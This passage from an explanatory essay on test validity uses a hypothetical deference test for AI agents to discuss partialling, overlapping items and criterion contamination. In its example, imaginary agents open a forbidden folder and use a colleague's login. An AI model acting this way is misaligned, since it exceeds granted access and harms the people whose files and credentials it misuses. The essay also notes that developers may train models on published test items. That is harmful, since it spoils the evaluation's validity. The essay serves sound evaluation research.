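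Even a moderate overlap can cause trouble. The personality and behaviour halves of the Psychopathy Checklist correlated 0.50 in this sample, so each residual still correlated 0.87 with its original. The behaviour half kept its pattern of relations almost unchanged (0.98), but for the personality half the similarity was only 0.20. Men with high residual scores on the personality half tended to be more fearful, although many theories associate psychopathy with a lack of fear. (The index gives the most weight to measures with large units, so the exact values matter less than the contrast.)

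Partialling would damage the deference test even more. Suppose the company predicts the total score from the four access and credential items and keeps the residual. With the correlations assumed for the example, the residual amounts to the number of failures on the other six items minus 0.75 for each access or credential failure. The table gives this score for the two imaginary agents from the count of facets and for one that fails nothing.

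| Agent | Access and credential failures | Other failures | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| No failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Low scores mean more deference, so agent A, which opened the forbidden folder and used a colleague's login, now appears more deferential than an agent that did nothing wrong. Across all agents, the residual correlates at −0.10 with the auditors' figure, whereas deleting the four items leaves a correlation of 0.26. The residual measures whether an agent fails the other items more often than its access failures predict, rather than how deferential it is.

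Partialling can be reasonable when researchers know exactly what they are removing. Lynam and colleagues describe a 1941 study in which a test of mechanical ability predicted pilots' performance better when the regression also included verbal ability. The mechanical test had written instructions, so its scores partly reflected reading skill, which the regression removed. By contrast, access and credentials are two of deference's five facets, so partialling them out would remove part of deference itself.

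They don't object to every use of partialling. They recommend narrow, reliable scales and ask researchers to decide whether a conclusion is about the original scale or the residual. Researchers should always report the ordinary correlations next to the partial ones, so readers can see how much partialling changed them.

### A decision procedure for the deference test

These methods work best in a particular order, because a choice made after seeing the correlations is hard to defend.

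1. **Fix the construct and its facets.** Before anyone calculates a correlation, the company writes down its definition of deference, the five facets and the items that belong to each. It should also list what lies outside the construct, such as competence or a habit of rummaging through files. The authors of this document will probably know what the auditors count, so it is better to give the task to people who don't.

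2. **Classify each overlapping item.** Experts sort the items and the criterion's entries without seeing the results. They then decide whether each match is a restatement, a behavioural sample, or a case of shared wording or a shared source, using the four conditions for a fair resemblance. An item can belong to more than one of these groups. The four access and credential items are behavioural samples, and they may also share a grader with the auditors' figure.

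3. **Change the criterion's source.** A second team records overstepping independently, with equally reliable methods. If the full test still correlates about 0.47 with the new figure, the company has no evidence of inflation from the old source and keeps the items. If the correlation drops to about 0.28, the company reports the lower figure as the test's predictive validity. It can still keep the items, because they cover two facets and predict the new criterion as well as the others do.

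4. **Repair what remains.** The company rewrites items that share distinctive phrases with its customers' instructions and has the experts check the new versions. It also reports access and credentials as a separate score if customers need to know about them.

5. **Delete only if every facet remains covered.** Restatements and true duplicates are the main candidates. Suppose the company had added an eleventh item that asked customers whether the agent had opened forbidden files during the months of the audit. This restates the criterion, and the access facet has two other items, so the company can delete it. If it had been the facet's only item, the company would first have to write a behavioural sample to replace it.

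The procedure removes none of the original ten items. The company may have to say that the test predicts overstepping less well than it had claimed, but the test still measures all five facets.

The company has to take the third step before it deletes anything. Otherwise it may no longer have scores on the four items to compare with the second team's figure.

A critic may still reject the list of facets, for example by arguing that access limits concern security rather than deference. But because the company published its definition in advance, the critic can dispute the definition itself without having to guess whether the company chose it to suit the results.

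### What others need to check the choice

Other researchers can't check any of this from a total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that developers routinely publish the content of each item, the test conditions, the models' responses and the scores on each item. As an example, its authors built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record keeps the original item separate from the text the model received, so researchers can check whether the wording changed.

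To let others check a decision about overlap, the company would have to add several things to that list:

- the dated definition of deference, with the facet assigned to each item
- the experts' classifications, including their disagreements
- each agent's figure from the auditors and from the second team, with the reliability of both
- the identity of whoever graded each item and each log
- the results for deleted items and for the earlier versions of rewritten ones

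Results for deleted items are probably the most important to report, though they are the easiest to leave out. They let anyone repeat the random deletions, choose a different set of suspicious items or restore the full test. Otherwise, readers can see only that the remaining items predict less well or no longer cover a facet.

If the company publishes the items, developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not. It could release the table of scores, the facet labels and the criterion figures first, and the full text only after it has retired the items. Readers could recalculate every correlation from the table, but blind sorting requires the text, so until the items are retired the company would have to let a few outside experts read them in confidence. It doesn't need to publish customers' logs, since the calculations require only one figure per agent from each audit team.
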